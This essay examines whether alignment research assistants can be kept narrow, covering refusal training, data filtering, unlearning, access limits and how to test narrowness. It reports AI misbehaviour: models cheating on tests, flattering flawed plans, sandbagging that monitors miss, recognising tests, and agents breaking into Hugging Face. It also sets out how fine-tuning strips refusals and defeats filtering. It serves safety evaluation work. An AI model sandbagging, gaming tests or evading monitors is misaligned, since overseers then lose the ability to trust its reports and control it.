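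A better classifier wouldn't help with requests that could come from either alignment or capabilities researchers. Suppose an assistant receives 500 requests from each group, and 300 of each 500 are ambiguous in this way. More accurate classification can improve only its handling of the other 400. If the assistant declines the ambiguous requests, it withholds 60% of the help that alignment researchers wanted, and if it accepts them, it gives capabilities researchers 60% of the help they wanted.

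In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger describes a method that avoids judging the user's purpose. Developers use human feedback to train an agent on one kind of problem, and also train it to halt when a situation differs too much from those it has practised on. This might stop an alignment assistant from running a company. It wouldn't stop the assistant from improving a reward model, because that work is familiar, but it might well stop the assistant from pursuing a new idea in alignment, which is unfamiliar by definition.

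Even a perfect boundary would hold only as long as nobody fine-tuned the refusals away.

### What filtering has removed

Filtering tries to keep a model from learning a subject by removing it from the training text, whereas refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered biology related to biological weapons from training data. They compiled a list of terms, such as "pathogen", and flagged documents that contained several of them. In one version, they then used a small text classifier to review some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

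O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data with some biology filtered out. In one test format, the filtered models scored no better than chance on the removed subject, and they showed no loss in unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the missing biology. The filtered models resisted relearning it much better than models with safeguards added after training, whose safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps.

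Rathi and Radford tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology, which is more like separating two kinds of AI research. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents from the training data, since a model can learn a subject from short passages. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. After token filtering, models with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, and their performance in biology did not noticeably drop.

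They estimate that an unfiltered model could learn to predict medical text as well as the filtered one with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the factor was only about 30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering much larger models. But the models they trained spanned far less than a 7,000-fold range of computing power, so the larger figure extrapolates a trend below the smallest one.

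Someone can get around filtering by supplying the missing knowledge later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on questions about dangerous biology. A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and it stopped models from using such passages. But no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

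### Removing knowledge afterwards

Filtering requires a developer to train a new model. Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from an existing one, which would be far cheaper.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used it on 20 well-known algorithms. They rewarded three small models for readable answers that revealed nothing about a chosen algorithm, then gave them programming problems that called for it. One model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, revealed nothing in 96% of its answers to questions about the algorithms. It still succeeded in 55.5% of its attempts at problems that called for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest route through a network, an ability that a test of questions alone would have missed.

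Without hints, the models between them recovered 11 of the algorithms, mostly the simpler ones. None recovered the other nine, including Strassen's method for multiplying matrices. When Zhao and colleagues added a step-by-step description in ordinary language, the models between them recovered all 20. Gemma-4-12B's success rate on Strassen's method rose from 0% to 88%.

Zhao and colleagues warn that unlearning may leave traces of the original knowledge, so their results probably overstate how much the models can reinvent. Whether a model remembered the algorithm or worked it out makes little difference to someone trying to keep it narrow. The nine failures are more encouraging because they show that a small model can't easily recover a difficult idea after unlearning it. However, a larger model might be able to, and anyone with a textbook can provide the description.

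### Why research skills are harder to remove than facts

Nobody in these experiments tried to remove the ability to do machine learning research, and there are good reasons to expect that to be harder.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise knowledge from a small part of the training text. It has worked less well on general tendencies that don't depend on particular facts, such as producing toxic language. Research skill lies between the two. A model can learn debugging from website code, how to design a fair comparison from medical trials, and how to read a graph from economics. A filter that removed all these sources would remove most of what an alignment researcher needs.

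The missing material would also be easy to replace. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would rent for a few hundred dollars at most. They argue that good data would be harder to get, since the biology documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Machine learning researchers, however, publish their papers and much of their code for free. An alignment assistant also has to read new papers to do its job, so its developer can't forbid the method that defeated the filter.

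Another technique, gradient routing, is meant to confine an unwanted ability to one part of the network from the start of training. It may tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does, because the model would tend to process related material in the same part of the network. This could work for virology, but if alignment and capabilities researchers debug their code in the same way, a model is unlikely to learn a separate debugging ability for each field.

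A developer could still leave some specialised knowledge out of the training data. For example, an assistant that tests small models rarely needs detailed accounts of how to run a training job across thousands of processors. If these were left out, someone repurposing the assistant would have to supply them, which would slow that person down but not stop them.

### An AI trained only on science

Hubinger's 2020 survey also describes a much more drastic way to leave knowledge out, which he calls STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal processing to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The model would have very little information about people, so it would be much worse at deceiving them. Hubinger also thought it might be less likely to become an agent, because a model that has to predict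 agents may turn into one.

He saw a gap in this protection, because a system limited to scientific reasoning could still design another AI, which might not have that limit.

Hubinger concluded that, unlike the other proposals in his survey, STEM AI "can't be used to do alignment work". Its safety comes from not thinking about humans, and aligning an AI with humans requires thinking about them. His conclusion is slightly too strong, because a system that knows nothing about people could still prove a bound on a neural network's output. But it holds for most alignment research, including any work on honesty, flattery or deception.

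STEM AI might advance AI capabilities rather than alignment, because designing a more efficient neural network is engineering that requires little knowledge of human psychology. Hubinger worried that technology from a STEM AI could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it any more likely to be aligned. He suggested using the system to develop inventions that might help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Emulated researchers could then work on alignment. But he was unsure whether this was possible or would help much.

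Filtering a language model is less extreme than this, but it involves the same conflict. A model that does alignment research has to study the subjects that developers would most like to remove from its knowledge, such as how people come to trust a machine and how AI systems escape detection.

### Limits on tools, access and users

A laboratory can also leave the model unchanged and restrict how it is used. It can run the model in an isolated workspace, connect it only to safety tests, cap its computing power, and give accounts only to the alignment team. The two Anthropic studies show that a model can still do useful work under such limits.

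These limits do less to prevent the assistant's discoveries from being used elsewhere. The half-hour runs in Chen and colleagues' study were too short to train a capable language model from scratch, but a run of that length can show which of two training methods works better. Anyone who reads the result can use the better method on a larger model, for any purpose.

Restricted access works better when combined with filtering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use supplied passages can be an advantage if the company keeps the model's weights private. The company could store sensitive knowledge in a database and open it only to trusted users. An alignment laboratory could similarly filter out detailed knowledge of large-scale training and keep the relevant papers in a library for its safety staff. A thief who copied the weights would get a less useful system.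 The arrangement wouldn't protect against a change in the laboratory's own plans, because the laboratory would have both the weights and the library.

### Whether capabilities research is easier to automate

Even a well-designed alignment assistant may be at a disadvantage. One reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research because it has objective measures of success and can recover from failure. The reader thought this difference might be inherent in the two problems, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove it. The people least worried about the difference would also advance capabilities fastest, so the reader saw laws or social pressure as the only remedy.

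A partial reply in Carlsmith's essay is that capabilities researchers also have trouble judging AI's work. Models cheat on the coding tasks that capabilities research depends on. If a company asks a model to review its plan for building AGI, the model may praise the plan's mistakes. Companies therefore have their own reasons to solve such problems, and the solutions would also help alignment.

A different reader doubted that companies would need to solve these problems. An owner could give an AI $100,000 and promise to press a reward button if it returned $1 billion. The owner would give lawyers, accountants and any angry victims another year to find any wrongdoing before pressing the button, and wouldn't have to understand anything the AI had done. Carlsmith had written that rewards like this arrive too slowly and too rarely to train on. The reader answered that people reached the Moon without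 practising on earlier Moon landings. If this is right, companies could automate much of the economy while learning little about how to judge work whose failures stay hidden.

Computing power may favour alignment. Large training runs take time however quickly researchers think, and capabilities research seems to depend on them more. Suppose a project spends a share *w* of its time waiting for computers, and AI makes the rest of the work ten times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

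1/(*w* + (1 − *w*)/10)

The speedup is about 1.8 times if half the research time is spent waiting, and 3.6 times if a fifth is. So AI could speed up alignment research twice as much as capabilities research even if it were equally good at both. The advantage would shrink if alignment researchers had to train many large models from scratch. Carlsmith thinks they might have to if ordinary training turns out to produce scheming.

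Alignment researchers are also at a disadvantage because they often have to guess about systems that don't exist yet, while capabilities researchers can experiment on the systems they have. This disadvantage should fade as those systems arrive and alignment researchers can study them directly. But a scheming system would try to hide what they were looking for, a problem capabilities researchers don't have when they measure the speed of a training method.

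On balance, the argument is strong for alignment research on hidden or irreversible failures, but weak for research on reducing measured failures.

### How companies divide AI labour

A general model could still do mostly alignment work if its owner chose to use it that way. Carlsmith calls this approach "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops, one in which AI helps build more capable AI and another in which AI helps people make such systems safe. The aim is to strengthen the safety loop enough to keep up with the capability loop, and to slow the capability loop if necessary. AI could help by doing alignment research, estimating risks, or strengthening the world's defences.

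Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubts that companies would make that decision. He points out that they already employ many human researchers and put most of them to work on capabilities. If a company thought that most of its human-level AIs should work on alignment, he sees no reason why it wouldn't assign most of its people to alignment now. A company that promises to change course once its systems become dangerous will probably have a competitor only a few months behind at that point, so it will still have competition as an excuse for continuing. Dickens would find the promise more believable if companies were already putting safety first.

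One reply to Dickens was that the share of research labour going to alignment may not have to rise. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, 50 of them in alignment, and then gains AI labour worth another 99,000. If it keeps the same 5% share, it will have the equivalent of 5,000 alignment researchers and 95,000 capabilities researchers, so whether 5% is enough depends on how much harder alignment becomes as systems improve. The person who replied still thought that even a few years' pause at roughly human level would help enormously, but that companies were unlikely to agree to one.

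Few AI developers state what share of their computing power goes to safety, and those commitments can be short-lived. OpenAI promised its superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by 2023, then disbanded the team in 2024. Anthropic's July 2026 figures are more informative because they describe actual use. Safety accounted for about 6% of its research computing power overall and 12% of the AI-driven part.

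These figures partly contradict Dickens. If AI-driven work used, say, 30% of the total, safety's share of the remaining work was

(6 − 0.3 × 12)/0.7 ≈ 3.4%

so Anthropic was giving safety a considerably larger share where AI did the driving. But 88% of the computing power for AI-driven work still went elsewhere, which is much closer to his prediction than to a company that points its AI mostly at alignment. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of labour. If capabilities experiments use more of it per researcher, safety's share of the AI's working time was higher than 12%.

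A company can raise that share without inventing a new kind of model, and it can lower it again just as easily.

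## How to test whether a research assistant is narrow

If an AI breaks into a well-defended test computer, it has the skill to do so, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the skill, because its testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. A developer who wants to show that an assistant is narrow can only point to failures, and these are stronger evidence the harder the testers tried to help the assistant succeed.

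Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of. The general model GLM-4.7 looked useless at post-training in one harness and scored 33.4% in another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A lower bound is enough to show that a model is dangerous, but showing that it is narrow requires an upper bound on its capabilities.

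### Three quantities

A test of narrowness has to measure how well the assistant does on alignment tasks, as well as how dangerous it is. A pocket calculator would pass a test that only measured danger, but it can't do alignment research.

Best dangerous performance is the highest score anyone can get the assistant to reach on tasks that could lead to serious harm, including capabilities research. This score depends on how much they spend, so *D*(*b*) is the best score a skilled team can reach with a budget of *b* dollars.

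Repurposing cost is the smallest budget that makes the assistant dangerous. If *L* is the score that counts as dangerous, it is

*C* = the smallest *b* for which *D*(*b*) ≥ *L*

Suppose two assistants both score 60% on alignment tasks and 2% on capabilities research, where a score of 40% would be dangerous. The first is a general model that its developers trained to refuse capabilities research. A team spends $500 removing the refusals, and its capabilities score rises to 50%. The second assistant's developers trained it from scratch on a small range of material, and after $100,000 of work its capabilities score is 6%. The repurposing cost, meaning the cost of reaching 40%, is at most $500 for the first assistant and probably above $100,000 for the second, though a better team might do it for less. Because the two assistants started with the same scores, only the repurposing cost distinguishes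 the narrow model from the general one trained to behave narrowly.

A dollar figure also needs a baseline, such as the cost of getting a freely downloadable general model to the same score. If the two costs are equal, a thief saves no money by stealing the assistant. But the costs can be equal because free models have improved, even if the assistant isn't narrow, so testers should report both costs.

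In the experiments on prompting and fine-tuning, repurposing some general models cost only between a few dollars and several thousand. AI agents may lower the cost further. Chen and colleagues put the model fees for one of their research agents at about $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, $10,000 buys 67 hours of a person's time or 2,500 hours of an agent's, not counting the cost of graphics processors. Agents like these could search for ways to repurpose an assistant, which would make both thorough testing and misuse cheaper.

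### What a run of failures proves

If an assistant has a chance *p* of succeeding at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate still consistent with *n* failures, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The last column of the table gives the chance that someone with 100 attempts would succeed at least once at that rate.

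| Failures in a row | Highest success rate still consistent | Chance of a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

An assistant that fails all twenty attempts at a task could still succeed about one time in seven. It takes 299 failures in a row to rule out a success rate above 1%, and even a 1% rate would be enough for a patient attacker. Retrying is especially effective in hacking, where a program can check immediately whether an attempt worked.

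Testers can work backwards from the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make. To be 95% confident that an attacker with *k* attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, they need

*n* = *k* × ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58*k*

failures in a row, or about 5,800 for an attacker with 100 attempts. OpenAI already thinks about attackers this way when it tests whether a model resists jailbreaks. As OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains, an attacker gets a budget of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes its tests of a new model.)

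All these figures assume independent trials, which is rarely quite true. Suppose testers make 300 attempts by trying ten tasks 30 times each. If every attempt at the same task fails for the same reason, they effectively have only ten results, and the highest success rate consistent with those results is 26% rather than 1%. A bug in the harness could make all 300 attempts fail. The figures also apply only to the tasks and methods the testers tried, so even a very large number of failures in a bad harness wouldn't show how the assistant would perform in a good one.

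Testers can check how well they elicit hidden skills by planting some. They could train a copy of a general model to fail the dangerous tasks unless the prompt contains a secret word, then see whether a team can uncover the skills without knowing the word or which models are disguised. Suppose the chance that an assistant has a hidden skill is 50% before testing, and the team finds nothing. If the team usually uncovers half of the planted skills, the chance falls only to 33%. If it uncovers 90%, the chance falls to 9%, and at 99% it falls to 1%. A real hidden skill may be harder to find than a planted one, but a team that can't find planted skills shouldn't certify that an assistant is narrow.

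A small test should also count against the developer. Chen and colleagues rejected a training method for harming general ability only if the trained model's 95% interval fell entirely below the original model's. That rule is reasonable for finding promising methods, but a test with fewer questions is easier to pass because its intervals are wider. A claim of narrowness should instead require the top of the interval for dangerous performance to fall below a fixed limit, so that a developer who tested too little would fail.

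### OpenAI's thresholds

Developers already test new models against capability thresholds, which are levels of skill that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI self-improvement, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, shown either by a superhuman research-scientist agent or by several months in which a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024.

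OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. To imitate a determined attacker, its testers use the model's highest settings, the best harness available and a version that almost never refuses. An internal safety group then reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold, hasn't crossed it, or needs further study by experts.

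This process can support a claim that a model is dangerous, but a model that stays below High isn't necessarily narrow. OpenAI's models were already general before February 2026, when it first treated one as High in cybersecurity. Under the framework, elicitation should match the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, and should include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. If the weights stay private, such a test may miss what a thief, or OpenAI itself, could do by training the model further. Fine-tuned versions of a model below High ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a big increase in ability. That is a sensible way to save effort, but a test of narrowness has to measure the effect of fine-tuning.

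OpenAI could use the self-improvement threshold to test whether an alignment assistant is narrow by giving the assistant to its capabilities researchers and measuring how much it helps them. A narrow assistant should help them much less than a mid-career engineer would, while a general one that was good at alignment experiments would probably help about as much, because alignment experiments and capabilities research involve such similar engineering.

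*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted on a forum, objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a superhuman research scientist from systems that are already superhuman at narrow tasks. It adds that outside evaluators tested GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cyber risks and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), but not for self-improvement. Outside testing matters even more for narrowness, because a developer can make an assistant look narrow by not trying very hard to get it to succeed at other tasks.

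After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, experts also disagreed about whether the attack met the Critical cyber threshold, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). One thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. If people can't agree on whether a successful attack meets the threshold, they will struggle to agree that a model's repeated failures show it is below the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August.

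### Anthropic's thresholds

A model crosses the research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

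Neither criterion can show that a model is narrow. A general model may be far from replacing Anthropic's whole research staff. The pace of progress depends partly on how the company uses its models, so an assistant that works only for the alignment team might barely affect that pace, even if it could help the capabilities teams just as much. Staff surveys, which METR criticised Anthropic for relying on, can't show narrowness either, because employees can report how much an assistant helped with the work they gave it, but not what it could have done with other work. The policy's table of thresholds also has no separate entry for hacking, one of the skills an alignment assistant is most likely to have.

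When a developer argues that a model is safe from the risk of sabotaging the company that runs it, Anthropic lets the argument rely heavily at first on what the model can't do. But a model that is too weak for sabotage isn't necessarily narrow. Anthropic also admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### What the tests of Astra could show

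OpenAI used Astra's successes to show that it was dangerous. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that material from the test had got into Astra's training data, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. Its successes there would have been enough to show that it was dangerous. If Astra had failed on all 20 new flaws, that result alone would not have ruled out a success rate of nearly 14%.

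OpenAI had tightened its controls a few weeks earlier on the grounds that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. The developer of a supposedly narrow assistant would likewise have to rule out such capabilities.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Astra. In simulated environments, the model wrote malicious code, invented fake identities and planted malware in software repositories, according to Forkast. This too is evidence of danger. A model's failure in such a simulation would support a claim of narrowness only if the institute had also tried hard to improve the model's performance.

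### One number for general ability

OpenAI has also suggested basing shared safety thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For *N* tokens, where *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, it is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's closest approximation of a model's IQ.

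A perplexity threshold could miss a narrow but dangerous system, because a program that was superb at hacking might predict ordinary English badly. Measuring perplexity separately for each subject would be more useful. An assistant with a perplexity of 4 on alignment papers and 40 on hacking guides would look narrower than one with 4 on the papers and 5 on the guides. Rathi and Radford did something similar when they measured how badly their filtered models predicted medical text.

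Perplexity takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on a harness, but that also limits what it shows. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki concedes that it misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI's published perplexity values also come from its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Perplexity could help testers choose where to look for hidden skills, but they would still have to do the search.

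### Models that recognise tests or hold back

Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs that Astra recognised it was in a test in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. This is a bigger problem for tests of honesty than for tests of skill. A skill test still works if the model recognises it and tries its hardest, but a model might instead recognise a test of hacking and deliberately do badly. Testers can make their tasks harder to recognise as tests by taking them from records of real work, but they can't be sure that a capable model won't notice.

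When OpenAI told Astra to underperform without being caught, OpenAI's monitors didn't detect the sandbagging. This shows that reading a model's reasoning may not reveal sandbagging, though not that Astra would sandbag without being told to. OpenAI's framework suggests either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

Fine-tuning is probably the best method available. Testers can train the model on correct solutions to some of the dangerous tasks and test it on the others. If its score rises from zero to 60% after 50 examples, it almost certainly had most of the skill already. Rewarding successful attempts works less well, since a model that never makes a serious attempt never earns a reward. Training on written solutions avoids this problem but requires someone to write them. Fine-tuning may also teach the model something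 new, but the test is still valid, because a skill that anyone can easily add matters as much as one that was hidden.

Sandbagging is a particular worry with alignment assistants, because understanding how tests catch deceptive models is part of their job.

Even careful testers can conclude too much from not finding an ability. OpenAI reports no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the model's ability to evade monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical review of the system card, calls several of OpenAI's claims about what the model can't do unjustified, including the one about hidden reasoning. The criticism is fair, because not having seen an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it. OpenAI later added a similar caution to the card's alignment section, which now says that the absence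 of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### Cheating and tests that are too easy or too hard

Cheating can make an assistant look better at alignment research than it is. Chen and colleagues took precautions that would help, such as using the operating system to block the agents' access to the hidden tests. These precautions didn't prevent every attempt to cheat, so testers would also need to read the records of successful runs.

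Cheating on a test for dangerous capabilities can itself be evidence of one. If an agent fails to solve a hacking problem but breaks into the scoring server and steals the answer, testers shouldn't record a failure, because the agent has shown that it can hack.

Tests also stop being informative when every model gets nearly full marks. OpenAI has dropped two older tests of resistance to malicious instructions for this reason, and replaced ExploitBench with newer flaws because of contamination. A perfect score can still show that a model is dangerous, so tests so hard that every model scores zero are a bigger problem for a claim of narrowness.

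If an attack takes eight steps and an assistant can do each step half the time, it will complete the whole attack in 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%, of attempts. It therefore has a 92% chance of failing twenty times in a row. Testers who scored only complete attacks would probably conclude that it had no skill, although a person who helped with the hard steps could make it dangerous. Testers can detect partial skill by scoring each step separately and including tasks of every difficulty.

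### A test that could support the claim

To support the claim that an assistant stays narrow, a test would need roughly the following:

1. Before testing starts, the developer publishes the list of dangerous tasks, including capabilities research, and the success rate that would count as dangerous on each kind.
2. The assistant does useful alignment research in the same version that the testers will try to repurpose.
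3. An outside team with no financial interest in the result gets the weights, and the developer pays it more if it succeeds. It can remove refusals, build any harness and fine-tune the model.
4. The team works at three budgets, such as $100, $10,000 and $1 million, and also tries to reach the same success rates from a public general model.
5. The team receives at least ten disguised general models with planted skills, without knowing which they are. Even if it uncovers all ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 74%, so more would be better.
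6. At each budget, the team tries its best method once on each of at least 300 tasks of each kind, which an independent group has drawn at random from a larger pool and kept hidden until then. The testers score every step and count break-ins to the test system as successes.
7. The assistant passes at a given budget only if the top of the 95% interval is below the published limit for every kind of task.

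If the assistant failed all 300 capabilities research tasks at the largest budget, the developer could say that a skilled team with $1 million and the methods available at the time couldn't raise its success rate on such tasks above 1%. The developer would need to repeat the test whenever someone found a better harness or training method.
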